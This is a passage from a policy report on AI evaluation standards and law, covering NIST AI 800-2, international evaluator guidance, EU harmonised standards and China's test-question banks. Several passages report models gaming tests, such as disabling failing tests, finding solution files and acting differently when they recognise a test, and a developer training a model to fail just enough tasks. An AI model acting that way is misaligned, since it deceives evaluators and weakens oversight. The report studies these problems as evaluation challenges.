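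The fast track also helped because it let Britain avoid the drafting stage, when the United States, Germany and others could have rewritten the text or delayed it with arguments. DSIT chose ETSI for the AI code because companies have a major role there, its standards are free and its process is "usually fast". The speed caused problems in both cases. ISO/IEC 17799 contradicted an existing report when it came out, and ETSI published a definition that appears to be worded backwards.

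Much of the wording describes an outcome and leaves the method open. Under the AI standard, for example, a system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. This applies equally to a chatbot that looks up train times and an agent that sends its owner's email, even if nobody drafting the standard had seen such an agent. A rule listing approved settings for particular products would have gone out of date quickly and given countries more to disagree about.

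Adoption was also easy for the countries involved. Unlike the Common Criteria, BS 7799 did not require them to share secrets, build laboratories or trust foreign evaluators. Australia only had to change its legal references, and companies could keep many of their existing security measures.

These advantages are weaker for criteria for judging whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Outcome-based wording postpones the argument over tests and pass marks until an assessor has to decide whether a particular company complies. ETSI has already had to write a separate specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess AI systems against the new standard.

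## National AI evaluation institutes and their shared guidance

ETSI's AI standard leaves developers to decide how to test their models. Several governments now have institutes that test models, and these institutes are writing guidance on how to do it. So far they have agreed on much of the method for one common kind of test, but not on how to test agents (AI systems that use tools and take actions over many steps) or on what result should count as safe.

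### What NIST AI 800-2 asks of an evaluator

Other institutes have borrowed more from NIST AI 800-2 than from any other text. NIST's AI centre released this American draft on 30 January 2026. It covers benchmark tests that software can grade. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems, and based it partly on the centre's work with American AI companies.

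The draft takes an evaluator through three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that it also covers how to guard against cheating by models and how to state the uncertainty in a score. Three principles guide the design of a test:

- **Comparability:** the results should allow a fair comparison between models.
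- **External validity:** test conditions should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.
- **Cost control:** the evaluator should balance thoroughness against time and computing costs.

These principles can conflict. Suppose a bank wants to know which of two models answers customers' questions better. Giving both models the same instructions makes the comparison simple. But the bank would tailor its instructions to whichever model it bought, so a realistic test would tailor them to each model, which takes more work.

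NIST asked commenters on AI 800-2 which practices were already established and which were still emerging. That distinction is useful for deciding what to freeze, since established practices are less likely to need changing. NIST did not plan to publish the replies, so people who want to know the objections have to rely on commenters who posted their own. By contrast, anyone could read vendors' objections to the Federal Criteria after the 1993 workshop.

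Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. An average score can hide how consistent a model is. A model that scores 80 percent might get the same 80 percent of questions right every time, or it might get every question right on four tries out of five. In the first case, a bank using the model could avoid giving it the questions it always gets wrong. In the second, the bank could never be sure of any answer.

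A group of civil rights and civil society organisations praised NIST's guidance project in a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and hoped NIST would expand it. The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, warned in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that insurers, regulators and certifiers were beginning to rely on evaluation results, and asked NIST to cover evaluation for certification. The history of BS 7799 supports this request, since BSI had to write a second part before assessors could certify anyone against the standard.

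Government purchasing could give the voluntary draft more influence, as it did for the Orange Book. The centre has agreed to support evaluations when the General Services Administration buys AI for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. If those evaluations follow AI 800-2, vendors will have a reason to follow it too.

NIST does not seem to have finished it. Other institutes were still citing the initial draft in July 2026. NIST's news list for the centre from early December shows no final version, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft.

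The centre has also issued separate documents on related subjects. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics of evaluations, and NIST AI 800-4 covers monitoring after release. The November draft on uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST can revise one document without reopening the others, but evaluators must track several documents at different stages.

NIST has also had to keep revising its vocabulary of attacks on AI systems. It published the first edition in January 2024 and finalised a second in 2025, with a reorganised section on generative AI. On 9 November 2026 it released a third for comment, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which concentrates on agents. These revisions make me less confident that a body can settle its vocabulary early and leave it alone, because new kinds of systems bring new attacks that need names. But NIST can add terms without changing the meaning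 of old ones, and it puts the edition's year in the document number, so a report can state which definitions it used.

### The Network's consensus of February 2026

The ten members of the international network of AI institutes have been trying to agree on methods since November 2024. At a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

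In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they start
- report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test
- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is finding a model's best performance or its ordinary performance
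- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists can understand
- estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work better in some than in others

Few evaluators would object to any of the eight points, which made agreement easier but also limited what the agreement settled. An institute could follow them all and still have to choose its own prompts, graders and number of attempts.

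The US centre had a more detailed text ready. On 13 February, NIST said that the consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts, including its draft on benchmarks, and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. As with Britain's codes of practice, the country with a complete draft had the most influence on the shared text.

### What the July guidance fixes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance less than six months after NIST released the draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. It focuses on running existing tests that software can grade.

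| Subject | What the Network recommends |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Define the ability to measure before testing, and explain why the chosen benchmark measures it |
| Comparability | Grade every model by the same rules; let prompts and settings differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance |
| Elicitation | Improve prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another |
| Grading | If a language model grades the answers, compare its grades with human judgements on a sample |
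| Logging | Keep all inputs and outputs, and record the model version, provider, settings and exact test code |
| Versions | Number each version of a test, so that readers can trace a result to it |

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for instance by writing clearer instructions or giving it longer to reason. Without it, an evaluator may conclude that a model cannot do something when it only needed a better prompt. But if an evaluator tries twenty prompts and reports the best score, that score will be partly due to luck.

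The Network proposes splitting the questions into three groups. The evaluator uses a handful to explore, 70 to 80 percent to improve the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. A 400-question benchmark, for example, could be split into five questions for exploring, 295 for improving the prompts, and 100 for the final score.

This removes the bias but makes the score less precise. If a model gets half the questions right, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 questions and 5 points with all 400. An institute could then struggle to tell which of two models is better. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and points out that the number of questions matters more than the share, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark can use a smaller proportion for improving prompts.

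Elsewhere the guidance requires evaluators to explain a choice without making it for them. One example is how to count repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard task on one attempt in ten, and each attempt is independent. Its average score on that task is 10 percent. But if the evaluator gives it ten attempts and counts any success, its chance of passing is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

Both numbers are correct. The ten-attempt score may be the better measure for hacking, because an attacker can keep trying, while the average may be better for a customer who will ask once. Two institutes that follow the guidance could therefore publish very different scores for the same model, though their readers would be able to see why.

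The Network also describes problems that nobody has fully solved. Models sometimes cheat by searching for answers online, disabling a test they are failing, or finding a solution file left on the test computer. Evaluators can cut off internet access and search the transcripts for signs of cheating. Models that behave differently when they recognise a test are harder to deal with. Evaluators should report any sign of this recognition in the transcript, but a model can recognise a test without leaving a sign, and measuring this is still a research problem.

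This weakness affects every score, and better record-keeping cannot fix it. The official tests of OpenSSL's module also missed what happened in normal use, but its developers at least knew that the test mode was different, while an AI evaluator may not know of such a difference.

The Network and NIST already use different words for the same things. NIST's draft calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The Network uses "evaluation" for a single set of tests, which others often call a benchmark, and notes that others use "evaluation" for the whole activity. Both documents have glossaries, so readers can work out the differences. But the institutes wrote them within months of each other, before anyone had built much on either one, and aligning the terms then would have taken very little work.

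The Network's guidance also refers readers to NIST's draft for more detail on most subjects, and that draft could still change. If NIST rewrites a practice in the final version, the Network will have to check whether its own advice still holds. This is a small risk for voluntary guidance, which the Network can correct quickly. It would be more serious if a law or contract cited the guidance, because people would then need to know which version of each text applied.

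### Agents, systems and other open questions

The guidance does not cover several kinds of evaluation that matter for safety:

- agents that carry out long tasks
- attempts to get around a model's safeguards
- propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help
- assessments that need an expert in the subject

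An institute deciding whether a new model could help someone attack a power company would probably need most of these. It could learn from a benchmark score that the model knows a lot about industrial control systems, but not whether the model could carry out an attack or whether its safeguards would prevent one. The Network started with benchmarks because new evaluators are likely to run them first. That is reasonable for a first document, but the tests that are easiest to standardise are not always the most important for deciding whether to release a model.

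Members of the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had been testing agents together for at least a year. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), published by the network, describes a joint exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan. The institutes tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. They were mainly trying to develop shared methods, so the exercise is better evidence of how hard agents are to test than of which agents are safe.

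In July 2026 the Network's guidance still left out agents, saying that they raise extra questions of method, such as how reliable an agent is, what software surrounds it and how to isolate it from other computers. It referred evaluators to NIST AI 800-2 and to work by METR, a non-profit evaluation group, and other researchers. According to The Box Commons, the NIST draft covers an agent's tools and supporting software, its budget, and the conditions under which a test should stop. The national draft therefore went further than the international guidance on agents, the subject that was changing fastest. After the Network's July meeting in Seoul, the AI Security Institute reported that agents would get particular attention next.

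The members had also listed five open questions in February. By July, three institutes had published their own answers.

| Question in February 2026 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should an evaluation start from a theory of how a model could cause harm? | No agreed rule |
| What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? | France suggests starting with the decision the results will inform, then running cheap tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile; the Network still calls the question open |
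| What should evaluators publish? | Canada suggests publishing aims and methods but withholding dangerous details |
| How flexible should report templates be? | No agreed template |
| How should they test whole systems as well as models? | Singapore suggests realistic test environments and a mixture of automatic and human grading |

How to test systems matters because people rarely use a model on its own. A company's chatbot combines a model with instructions, filters, documents and access to other software. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that users encounter benefits and risks through the whole system. A model that passes its tests can still reveal customers' records if the company gives it access to the wrong database. The same problem arose with the Orange Book, when customers connected a rated computer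 to a network that nobody had evaluated.

These three answers come from individual institutes, and the other members have not adopted them. Publishing them was still more useful than waiting for all ten members to agree, because evaluators can try Singapore's approach now and report where it fails. France gained experience the same way, using fixed-time security evaluations years before a European standard existed.

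### Changes at the US centre

The institute that wrote the most influential draft has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, so the new name does not mean the centre works only on AI that surpasses people.

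The centre is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, but the White House has taken a larger role. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would start reporting to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

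ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the new arrangement as informal. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or play down findings to please the AI industry. Others thought closer ties might bring the centre more attention and money. The turnover is already a problem for anyone relying on the centre's drafts. ITSEC's experts moved to another project, and its promised revision never appeared. A small centre with no permanent director could easily leave AI 800-2 unfinished too.

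According to the Associated Press, the centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of certain AI systems. However, the centre's news list includes the October and November guidance and an item about GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August. The centre may have kept reporting on Chinese models but not on American ones, though the list alone is not enough to confirm this.

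*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance from NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is designed to be revised. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's controls. The agencies labelled the document version 1.0 and expected new technical solutions to change the details. They tied the practices to NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance, so organisations can keep their general procedures for handling incidents while the advice on agents changes.

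### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The US government has been much less open about how it will judge the most advanced models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a process with three main steps:

1. A small group of national security officials develops classified benchmarks for a model's hacking abilities, with a classified threshold.
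2. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary. The order asks companies to share previews before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework but kept the text secret. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the administration would not disclose who had seen the text.

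CBS News (2026) later reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A month after that, the Federation of American Scientists found no public definition of a covered model or criteria for choosing trusted partners. The framework seems to have remained unpublished through early December.

The White House has called a text final, but most of the people it affects cannot plan around it. A small company, for example, cannot tell whether its next model will cross the threshold, so it does not know whether to allow an extra 30 days before launch.

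*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big developers had read the rules in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Open-source developers have a particular interest in the rules because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so they would need to know about a problem before release.

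Outside researchers will have no text of the new benchmarks to examine, so they can't check whether the benchmarks overstate or miss a model's hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG shows why this is risky. The NSA had in effect checked its own work, and outsiders had to make the danger public.

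The federation proposes letting federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the classified standards. These centres already have secure facilities and skilled staff, and AI developers do not fund them. This would be an improvement, but the centres depend on government contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agencies whose work they would check. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Publishing them would carry little risk, because telling a power company what security it needs before it can receive an advanced model gives an attacker almost no help.

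### What an institute needs to keep secret

Evaluators need to keep some details of their tests secret. If the questions become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then shows only that the model has seen the answers. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could also serve as instructions for making one. A developer that knew the exact tasks and pass mark could train its model to fail just enough tasks to stay below that mark.

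An institute can publish its evaluation method and keep the test questions private, just as the government published the DES cipher and users kept only their keys secret. NIST began doing this in July 2026 with a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the programme as a way to get more objective results than public benchmarks give. The first tests cover models that handle both images and text.

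Canada's AI safety institute makes a similar distinction in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the country's industry department, ISED. It says evaluators should explain what a test was for and how they ran it, but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful ways around safeguards. If the American framework followed this approach, the White House could publish who makes each decision, how long it takes, how a developer can challenge it and, in general terms, what hacking ability makes a model "covered". It could keep the tasks and the exact scoring classified.

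Keeping test questions private also prevents outside researchers from finding badly worded questions or errors in the answer key. An institute that does this therefore needs reviewers who can read the questions but did not write them. It can also release old questions once it has replaced them, so that others can check whether the earlier results were sound.

### How quickly tests wear out

Institutes will have to replace their test questions often. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, after software developers checked them for fairness. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33 percent of them at the time. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 81 percent.

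In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The benchmark had lasted 18 months, and the initial check had not caught these faults. As with the Orange Book, people found many of the faults only by using the criteria.

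Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with its cyber ranges, the simulated company networks it uses to test whether a model can hack into an organisation. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat even the small, weakly defended range. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every run they completed, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

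The institute had hardened this network and had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. But the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, so the result does not prove that they could break into a well-guarded company. Still, only eight months passed between the first success on the easy range and reliable success on the hardest one.

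The setup error also shows why the Network wants version numbers on tests. If the institute corrects the error, later models will face a slightly harder range, and readers will need to know which version produced each result. Not correcting it would keep the scores comparable but leave a known fault in the test.

Standards often take longer to write than these tests took to become too easy for models. Britain's AI cyber security code became a European Standard in ten months, which is unusually fast. If a standards body had specified the easy range in a draft in April, models would have beaten the hardest range before the body could publish the standard.

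Institutes should leave the names of particular tests out of the criteria they freeze. The criteria can describe the ability that matters, such as breaking into a hardened company network without human help, and institutes can list the current tests for it separately. FIPS 140-3 already works this way, with general requirements from ISO/IEC and a separate NIST list of approved algorithms.

A test can also remain useful for one purpose after it stops being useful for another. The British range can no longer show which of the two OpenAI models is the better hacker, because both succeed. But it did show that they had reached a dangerous level, and the institute considered that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of their hacking abilities. Once a model crosses such a threshold, the institute needs harder tests to find out how much further the model can go, and tests of safeguards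 to decide how to respond.

The Network's advice on method should stay useful longer than any of these tests. Evaluators will still need to keep the questions they use to improve prompts separate from those they use for the final score, however capable models become. The advice on cheating will probably become outdated sooner, since more capable models may find tricks that current transcript searches miss.

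### The Paris Declaration and the Manchester Compact

Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

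The standard format would settle how flexible a report template should be, one of the questions the Network's members left open in February. The repository could include testing protocols and benchmarking tools as well as results, which would help countries that cannot afford to develop their own. But the declaration sets no deadline for either and does not assign the work to anyone. It only recognises that existing groups such as the Network can help.

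Of the Network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed the declaration. Finland and the Netherlands also signed, and both belong to the European Union, which is a member. The United States did not sign, so the declaration could produce a reporting format that the US centre does not use, even though the Network's method comes largely from an American draft. The US government could still adopt the format later, as it adopted an ISO/IEC text for FIPS 140-3, but that adoption took many years.

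The signatories left national governments to set the pass marks. Developers are to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, with independent evaluators checking that they do. This division is practical because countries differ on how much risk to accept.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which his government will seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover independent checks on AI and the disclosure of risks and incidents, among other subjects. China is not in the Network, so the compact could bring shared evaluation to a country whose developers make many of the most widely used open models.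 Governments would also have to trust each other's evaluators, which was difficult even for allies when they were comparing only operating systems.

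## AI laws that depend on technical criteria

A developer can ignore guidance from NIST or the Network without breaking the law. The European Union, China and California have binding rules for AI, but all three leave much of the technical detail to other documents. In the EU, standards bodies are supposed to write these documents. In China, a government standards committee wrote them, and in California, each large developer writes its own.

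California's developers had to publish their criteria about three months after the governor signed the law. China had detailed tests just over six months after its rules took effect. The EU had a usable standard on one of ten topics after 26 months, and by then it had postponed the duties the standards were meant to support.

### How a standard gets legal force in the EU

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It places its heaviest duties on companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as systems that rank job applicants, help the police or run part of a power grid. These systems must, among other things, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act does not specify which errors a company that sells software for ranking applicants should count, or how many are acceptable.

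Harmonised standards are meant to help with such questions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act before citing it in the Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers, but only once it has been cited. A company can comply in some other way, but it then has to show that its approach meets the requirements.

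Publication alone therefore changes little. ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, apparently gives nobody this presumption.

### What the Commission requested, and why it came late

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Two years later, it replaced that request to match the final law. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten topics: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and how to assess whether a system complies.

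The Commission wanted testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but it accepted standards that specify a process or a method. A standard on accuracy could specify how a company must measure its software's errors and leave the company to decide how many are acceptable.

The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. CEN and CENELEC also had to report their progress every three months, so the first report was due after the deadline. In September 2024 they had already told the Commission about "significant delays", and it seems unlikely that anyone expected them to finish on time.

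The Commission blamed the delays on complex, new subject matter. It also allowed the committee to use ISO/IEC texts only if they fitted the Act's definitions and purpose as well as EU values. ISO/IEC management standards mostly help an organisation control risks to its own goals, while the Act covers risks to other people's health, safety and rights. Even if an international text had been ready, it would probably have needed a lot of rewriting.

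The timetable was also unrealistic. According to CEN and CENELEC, a harmonised standard takes an average of 4.3 years from the start of drafting to citation. Counting from the request in May 2023, the standards would be cited in about September 2027. The Act's first high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, so the standards were late for the Act even though they were no slower than usual for European standardisation.

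### Skipping the final vote

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. First, a small group of experts already active on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. Second, if countries approved a draft at the Enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the final vote.

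The second change means the committee can wait until the next version to address comments from the Enquiry. Suppose a hospital points out that a draft on logging would record patients' names unnecessarily. The committee could agree and still publish the draft unchanged. This is reasonable for small faults, because the committee has promised to start on the next version immediately. It is risky for serious ones, because a company that follows a faulty standard would still be presumed to comply once the Commission had cited the standard. The Commission's check is the main protection against this.

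Speed also made it more important to know who was writing the drafts. CEN and CENELEC say that the committee has had the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small companies, universities and civil society groups. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the first standard from the start. But one organisation questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee, and later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

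People should at least be able to read the finished standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. Outsiders who wanted to check the ISO standard containing Dual_EC_DRBG had to buy it.

### Where the drafts stand

CEN and CENELEC have finished one of the main standards, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. Three other standards entered the Enquiry in May as drafts (marked "prEN"), according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

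| Standard | Subject | Latest listed step | Forecast publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 | Published in July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry, May 2026 | Not listed |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry, 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry, 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |

The cybersecurity draft reached the Enquiry stage eight months late, and the logging draft reached it 15 months late. Both are also forecast to miss the end-of-2026 target. According to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the committee is still developing 35 documents, though not all of them support the Act.

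The first standard, EN 18286, covers how a company organises its work, including its documentation and its control over a system from design to retirement. A company that sells software for ranking applicants can use the standard to show that it has a proper procedure for testing accuracy, but not that the software is accurate enough. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything".

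The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286. At that speed, it would cite the logging standard around the end of August 2027, three months before the first postponed duties begin. The Commission's request expires in February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it before then.

### The Digital Omnibus moves the dates

By October 2025 the missing standards had strengthened calls to pause the high-risk duties, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission to publish AI Act guidance on interplay with GDPR* (2025) reported. The following month the Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications. The duties would start a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

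*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

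Lawmakers gave two main reasons for postponing the law's dates. Standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities and assessment arrangements that would apply the law. Lawmakers also thought that keeping the old dates would raise companies' costs too much.

Fixed dates let companies plan and leave those on the drafting committee with less to gain from slow work. Nobody has shown that any company deliberately slowed the drafting. But the EU could face the same problem again in late 2027 if standards on subjects such as accuracy are still missing.

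### The fallback nobody used

If standards fail to appear, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of compliance. It may do so if it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time and if, for example, CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline. Once it cites a standard, it must repeal the parts of its specifications that overlap with it.

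Common specifications are therefore criteria designed to be temporary. Yet the 2026 regulation lists them among the documents that were late. The Commission may have expected CEN and CENELEC to finish soon enough, and it would have needed many of the same experts to write the specifications. Companies might also have had to adjust twice, first to the specifications and then to the standards.

These are good reasons not to write specifications for all ten topics, but they are weaker for a topic such as logging, where the committee was already months behind schedule. A short specification could have settled which events the ranking software must record and how long the company should keep the records. A later standard could have added detail without making those records useless.

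### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU moved faster on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for which it relied on a code of practice instead of a harmonised standard. Independent experts began leading the drafting in September 2024, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups. After three drafts, they published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties for these models began.

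The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Most of the large American developers signed the whole code, but xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code was quicker partly because it has less legal force. Developers can rely on the code to show how they meet their duties, but the European Parliament and Council confirm that it gives no presumption of compliance. National standards bodies also did not have to vote on it or withdraw conflicting texts.

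The Act's review clause directs the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate revisions of the code where appropriate, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no interval for them. The 2026 regulation kept the duty to assess whether codes are adequate and publish the result, but removed the Commission's power to make this code binding on every developer through a separate legal act. As a result, the code is easier to change, but a developer that dislikes it can more easily opt out.

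The EU thus had detailed expectations for the newest and least understood models before it had them for hiring software. It used a different instrument for each, which probably explains much of the difference in timing. The code also had to cover far fewer companies, many of which already had safety policies that the drafters could build on.

### China's question banks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion has to file it with the government and submit a safety assessment. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that a separate document supplied more specific and practical requirements.

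Later in 2023, TC260, the government's technical committee on cybersecurity, released a draft of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* for comment. It published the final version, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024.

The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and promoting terrorism or pornography. Another nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

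A company writes its own banks of test questions and then samples from them. It can run the assessment itself or hire somebody else.

| Test | Size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
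| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% show none of the risks |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% show none of the risks |

The company has to pass the first test three times, once with people judging the answers, once with a keyword search and once with software that classifies text. It could pass the second test by making the model refuse everything, which the third test discourages. The third test's questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health.

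A sample of 1,000 gives a fairly precise score. A model that would answer 92 percent of the whole bank acceptably has about a 99 percent chance of passing one of these checks. At 88 percent, the chance falls to about 3 percent.

The bigger weakness is that the pass mark applies to the combined score for all the risks. The document recommends at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern promoting terrorism, a model could fail all 50 and still score 97.5 percent by passing the rest. A separate minimum score for the most serious risks would prevent this. Each company also writes its own questions, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

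### From technical document to national standard

TC260 turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. A draft came out in May 2024, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Cybersecurity Technology*. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China (2025) issued the final text, also titled *Cybersecurity Technology*, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.

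The main numbers stayed the same, but many of them moved to an appendix "for reference".

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | Main text of GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 90% must pass | 90% must pass |
| Sample sizes and refusal rates | Required | Moved to the reference appendix |
| Building on another company's model | Only if that model is filed with the government | No rule |
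| Users who keep entering banned content | Act after three times in a row or five in a day | The company sets and announces its own limit |
| Chips | Assess whether supplies are secure and stable | No rule |
| Hidden "backdoors" in a model | No rule | Inspect regularly and fix |
| Models that run on a user's own device | No rule | Filter answers, keep logs and update the software |

The move to the appendix changed less for question banks than for sample sizes and pass marks. TC260 had already worded the banks' minimum sizes with "should", and falling short of a "should" provision did not affect the overall result. It had worded the sample sizes and pass marks with "shall", so the new standard gives companies more freedom on those, except for the 90 percent mark.

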